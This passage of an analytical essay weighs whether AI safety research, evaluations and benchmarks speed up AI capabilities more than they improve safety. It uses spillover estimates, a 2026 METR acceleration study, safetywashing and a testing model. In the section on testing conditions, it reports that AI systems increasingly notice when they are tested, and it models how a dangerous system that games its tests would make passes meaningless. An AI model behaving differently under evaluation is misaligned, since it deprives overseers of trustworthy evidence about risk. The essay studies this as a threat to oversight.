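Someone else might also have found the improvement before the launch. If advanced AI is five years away and another team would have found the improvement in two, engineers will have it at launch either way. The paper's only lasting effect is whatever extra research the better models made possible during those two years. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post from 2023, says most advances in AI have come from broad insights combined with trial and error, with little detailed understanding of the models. That suggests other people would often have reached the same result by trial and error. But trial and error gets more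 expensive as models grow, and a commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) worried that this would push engineers to look for ideas in interpretability papers instead.

The improvement also has to ease something that was holding developers up. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has looked at how a strict bottleneck limits the benefit of faster coding. If coding takes half of a team's time and nothing else can go faster, instant coding would at most double the team's output. Ryan Greenblatt's less strict version treats progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. Under this formula, an interpretability tool that does the work of 10% more researchers speeds up software progress by about 5%. The speed-up would be larger if the tool also helped the company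 avoid failed experiments.

If there is a 50% chance that a leading developer keeps the 5% improvement, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have found it before launch, the expected speed-up is about two days. Someone with access to a developer's records could estimate this much more accurately, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that a useful paper must have saved months.

### When AI does the research

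METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic gives some idea of how quickly these inputs are changing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was an index of scores on many benchmarks. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

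METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra power causes part of the acceleration. METR's finding doesn't rule out this explanation, because it concerns the computing power used to train models, not the power used for experiments.

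The disagreement matters for spillover because it affects how much of a head start remains at launch. Suppose a paper puts developers eight days ahead, and AI progress then doubles in speed before the launch. If the doubling comes from an outside source, such as new data centres, the head start shrinks to four days, because developers now cover the same ground in half the time. If it comes from AI doing the research, being ahead also means having better AI researchers. The lead in ability then grows along with the pace, and the paper still brings the launch forward by eight days. On METR's 80%, we are close to this second case, and on Tadepalli's figure we are closer to halfway between the two.

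AI-run research also changes which findings are worth most. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
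2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so after several months of faster progress the figure must be higher still, maybe around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. If Cotra is roughly right, a finding that once saved a researcher a week of work now saves less than a day. A finding that saves computing power keeps more of its value, because adding AI agents doesn't add chips. So anyone estimating spillover in late 2026 should worry less about papers that teach engineers something they could have worked out, and more about papers that reduce the computing power that models or experiments need.

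When research speeds up, rivals rediscover improvements sooner, but the launch also comes sooner, so the chance that someone else finds an improvement before launch need not change much.

All of these estimates could be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that the acceleration is hard to see without access to the models Anthropic has not released. If well-informed outsiders can miss a doubling of the overall pace, an estimate that a paper saved two days rather than six is not very reliable.

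### Benchmarks that measure ability under another name

Some research called safety work mostly makes models better in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was among safety benchmarks. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single number, which captured about 70% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this number matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

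The two rankings matched closely for benchmarks of how much people like a model's answers, which some developers had treated as a measure of alignment. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as good a guide to general ability as a typical test designed to measure it. A company could raise its score by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

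These percentages are out of date because they describe models from 2024 and earlier. The method is still useful for planning a benchmark, particularly because Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct from ability. A high correlation is a warning that developers who aim for a good score may produce more spillover than safety. It doesn't prove this, since larger models may be safer in some respects. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

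### What the safety gain might be

Interpretability has the less certain record. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Neel Nanda says that the field had so far had fairly little effect on either capabilities or safety, mostly because people weren't yet very good at it. Since then, it has been used to cut one model's hallucinations by more than half and to help a developer trace unwanted behaviour to particular training examples. Neither result shows that it can expose a model that is hiding a dangerous aim, which is the main hope for it. According to the post, spillover and safety gain are likely to grow together as the tools improve. If so, researchers can't assume from its record so far that interpretability will remain harmless or that its safety gain will remain small.

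Evaluations have achieved more, mainly by giving people information that companies would not have given them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Neither review directly made a model safer, so their safety gain depends on whether someone acts differently because of them.

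Bostrom builds this into a version of his timing model. A developer has an advanced system and thinks its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developer tests the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each test, the developer updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working.

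The initial estimate, the average of the seven possibilities, is 50%. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Three passes in a row lower it to 9%. Such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they are fairly good at identifying systems that are obviously too dangerous to launch.

Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by making the launch safer and sometimes earlier. A developer that would otherwise have waited as a precaution can launch sooner after its system passes several tests. The gains look small in his results, partly because he assumes infrequent and insensitive tests. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

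Testing conditions in 2026 are worse than in this model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new AI system where they used to get weeks, and that these systems increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators also have to keep good relations with the companies, because the companies give them access voluntarily. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and avoid half the failures it would otherwise have had, a pass lowers the estimate in Bostrom's model from 50% to only about 40%, and if it can avoid all of them, a pass doesn't change the estimate.

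### Three invented projects

The three projects here and their inputs are invented. They use the running example of a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year.

The first project is an interpretability paper that explains how models store information and shows engineers how to save 5% of training compute. Its expected speed-up is the two days calculated above. It also gives safety researchers a better way to look inside models, which advances their work by one day after allowing for the chance that someone else would have found the same thing.

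The second is a test of whether a model could help someone make a pandemic virus. The evaluator keeps the tasks secret and gives the results only to the developer and a government agency. The test speeds up AI progress by a tenth of a day. There is a 2% chance that the developer responds to a bad result by holding back an advanced system for sixty days and using the time well. At the fast rate of safety progress Bostrom assumes for early in a pause, that delay would lower the risk from 10% to 8.2%.

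The third is a benchmark of AI research skill, with the tasks and a ranking of models available to anyone. Developers use it to choose between versions of their models, which speeds up AI progress by three days. The public and governments learn a little more about how fast AI is improving, which is worth half a day of safety work.

| Chances per million (a plus sign means the project is good) | Interpretability paper | Private test | Public benchmark |
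|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 29 | 359 | 14 |
| Net effect for the living, if 0.75% die each year | +4 | +338 | −23 |
| Net effect for the living, if 2.5% die each year | +90 | +290 | +107 |
| Net effect for a longtermist | −29 | +356 | −72 |

The paper is acceptable on the person-affecting view but not on the longtermist one. It advances safety by half a day for each day it advances AI, which is just enough for people now alive but only half of what a longtermist requires. It would be acceptable on both views if it advanced safety by more than two days, and on neither, at the actual death rate, if it advanced safety by less than about 0.85 of a day. The verdict therefore depends on how much the finding helps safety researchers compared with everyone else.

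The private test is good on both views, even after subtracting the people who would die during a sixty-day delay. This depends mainly on the chance that the developer acts on the result. If that chance is zero, the test has no safety gain, only its small spillover. The net effect also depends on how the developer uses the delay. If sixty days of waiting reduced the risk no faster than ordinary safety work does, the net effect would fall to +13 for the living and +31 for a longtermist, and at the higher death rate the test would do the living more harm than good. These figures may be too low, though, because a bad result is most likely when the system is dangerous, which is also when a delay would help most.

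The benchmark is bad on both views at the actual death rate and good for the living at the higher one. A promise to act on its scores could change this. Suppose a government might respond to a high score by requiring a well-used sixty-day wait before a launch. The benchmark would be worthwhile for the living if it had about a one in 750 chance of bringing this about, and for a longtermist if it had a one in 250 chance. These chances are so small that the benchmark's designers should be suspicious as well as hopeful, since almost anyone can persuade themselves that their work has a one in 250 chance of changing a law. A written commitment by a company or a regulator to respond to a particular score would be much better evidence than the designers' own estimate.

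Someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to move fast at first and slow down at the end ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") should especially favor the private test, because it makes the final stage more careful. They have less reason to favor the benchmark, which speeds up earlier progress without giving anyone a reason to slow down at the end.

### Whether to publish

A researcher who has finished a paper must decide how widely to share it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes a range of options, from sharing a document with a few trusted people, to posting on a forum where many readers care about safety, to presenting at a major conference. Wider publication lets more people build on the work, attracts newcomers, earns the field respect and exposes mistakes, but it also reaches many people whose job is to make AI more capable.

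The post recommends circulating risky findings privately at first and publishing the rest widely. Its criteria are roughly these:

- Nobody can unpublish a finding, so a researcher who is unsure should begin with caution and ask someone more experienced.
- Fundamental insights into how models work carry the most risk, because they can change how engineers design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less, and one more example of a known mechanism carries very little.
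- Most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small group of researchers, whom the author can often reach without publishing to everyone.
- A few findings account for most of the good and the harm, so five harmless publications don't show that a sixth, much more important one will also be harmless.
- Beginners needn't worry much, because a first project done without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

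Nanda thought the choice of project mattered more than whether to publish, since research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, who also responded, made a similar point and added that many methods for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Publishing those methods is less risky.

Soares argued for more secrecy. He supports interpretability research, and in 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first produce serious capability improvements and have to go private. He suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also said people should worry first about the capabilities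 research others were publishing openly.

One commenter replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights, but that it is also a set of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept AI progress being six months further along in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their own models and did so. In our running example, losing six months of safety work raises the risk by about half a percentage point. A longtermist should accept that if the tools would cut the remaining risk by more than about a twentieth, and people now alive should accept it if the tools would cut the risk by somewhat over a fiftieth. Cuts of that size seem a reasonable hope for tools that everyone uses, but much less so for a paper that only a few engineers will ever apply.

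Suppose that sharing the invented paper only with selected safety teams keeps 70% of the safety gain and 25% of the speed-up.

| Chances per million | Publish | Share with selected teams | Withhold from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living, if 0.75% die each year | +4 | +14 | 0 |
| The living, if 2.5% die each year | +90 | +36 | 0 |
| Longtermist | −29 | +6 | 0 |

At the actual death rate, both views favour selective sharing, although they disagree about publication. Withholding the paper from everyone is never the best choice here, because it forfeits the safety gain. Selective sharing loses its advantage if the finding is likely to leak, or if the trusted teams work for a developer that would use it to build a better model.

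Delaying publication by a year barely reduces the speed-up if the launch is five years away, because engineers will still have the improvement long before then. Delay helps when the launch might come before the publication date, which is more likely now than it was in 2023, or when safety teams can use the head start to prepare.

For evaluations, the best compromise is often to publish the results and keep the tasks private. The public then learns what a model can do, while developers get less help in training the next one. Keeping the tasks private also keeps the test informative, because developers who train on them could produce a model that passes without being any safer. The hypothetical benchmark could keep most of its half-day of safety gain this way.

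### When unsure between the views

Many people find both views partly convincing. They can average the two verdicts, weighted by how likely each view seems to be right. If 2.5% of people die each year, the views conflict over the paper: publication is better than selective sharing by about 55 chances per million for the living, but worse by about 35 per million for a longtermist. Averaging then favours publishing for anyone who gives the person-affecting view more than about a 39% chance of being right.

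This calculation assumes that a catastrophe is equally bad on both views. A longtermist might consider it a million times worse, because it also destroys a vast future. At that exchange rate, longtermism determines the result even for someone who gives it only one chance in 100,000 of being right. Neither exchange rate is obviously correct, and learning more about AI wouldn't show which to use. Weighted averaging is therefore most useful when its answer stays the same across a wide range of exchange rates.

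The alternative is a moral parliament, an imagined body in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A view with one delegate in 100,000 can't decide the result just because its stakes are enormous. Delegates can also trade, conceding on issues that matter less to them in return for support on issues that matter more.

The longtermists want the risk to be as low as possible and hardly mind when treatments arrive. The delegates for the living want treatments sooner, but they don't need an earlier launch to get them. They could agree to share the paper selectively in return for the longtermists' support for work that shortens the wait for treatments after a launch, such as preparing clinical trials and factories. Getting treatments to everyone a week sooner in this way could save up to about 1.2 million lives without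 making the launch riskier. A single interpretability researcher can't do much about factories, but a donor or a government with a budget for both could make this trade. The parliament's weakness is that its decisions depend on the rules for bargaining, which philosophers have not agreed on.

### Common errors

Some mistakes can reverse the answer even when the ethical view and the inputs are reasonable:

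- Counting the same deaths twice. Someone who adds the 1.2 million lives saved by launching a week earlier to the 1.2 million lost by launching a week later has counted the same people as both a gain and a loss.
- Crediting the speed-up with every life that advanced AI saves. Nearly all of those people would also live if the launch came a week later.
- Treating a week saved at one company as a week for the whole world. As with Anthropic's six-week training delay, the effect on when advanced AI arrives is probably much smaller.
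- Using different baselines for the two sides. If someone else would soon have found the improvement, they would probably have found much of what it offers for safety too. A researcher who uses this to shrink the speed-up has to shrink the safety gain as well.
- Adding up savings that overlap. If two papers each show engineers how to remove the same inefficiency, together they bring the launch forward by little more than one of them would.
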